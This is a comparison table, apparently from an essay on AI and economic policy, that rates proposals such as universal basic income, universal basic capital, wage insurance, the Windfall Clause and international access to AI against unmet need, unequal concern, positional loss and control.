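| Proposal | Unmet need | Unequal concern | Positional loss | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Reduced, but costly illness can use up the payment | Answered if everyone gets the same payment | Reduced if the rich pay for it | Remains |
| Universal basic services | Answered for the needs covered | Answered if quality is equal everywhere | Reduced where money cannot buy a better service | Remains |
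| Universal basic capital | Reduced, but dividends vary | Answered if everyone gets the same shares | Reduced | Reduced while people keep their voting shares |
| Sanders's fund | Depends on how Congress spends the money | Depends on how Congress spends the money | Reduced if payments are large | Owners lose power and the government gains it |
| A fund with 5% stakes | Barely reduced | Answered if everyone gets the same payment | Barely reduced | Remains |
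| Wage insurance | Reduced only for people who lose pay | Open to challenge, because higher earners get more | Remains | Remains |
| Byrne's fund | Depends on its size | Depends on how it pays out | Little change if the fund is small | Reduced only if its shares carry enough votes |
| Windfall Clause | Could fall greatly among the world's poorest | Arises only if the body paying out owes every country the same | Little change within rich countries | Remains |
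| International access to AI | Reduced where people have the internet and devices | Arises only if the provider owes every country the same | Reduced between countries | May grow if the provider can withdraw access |
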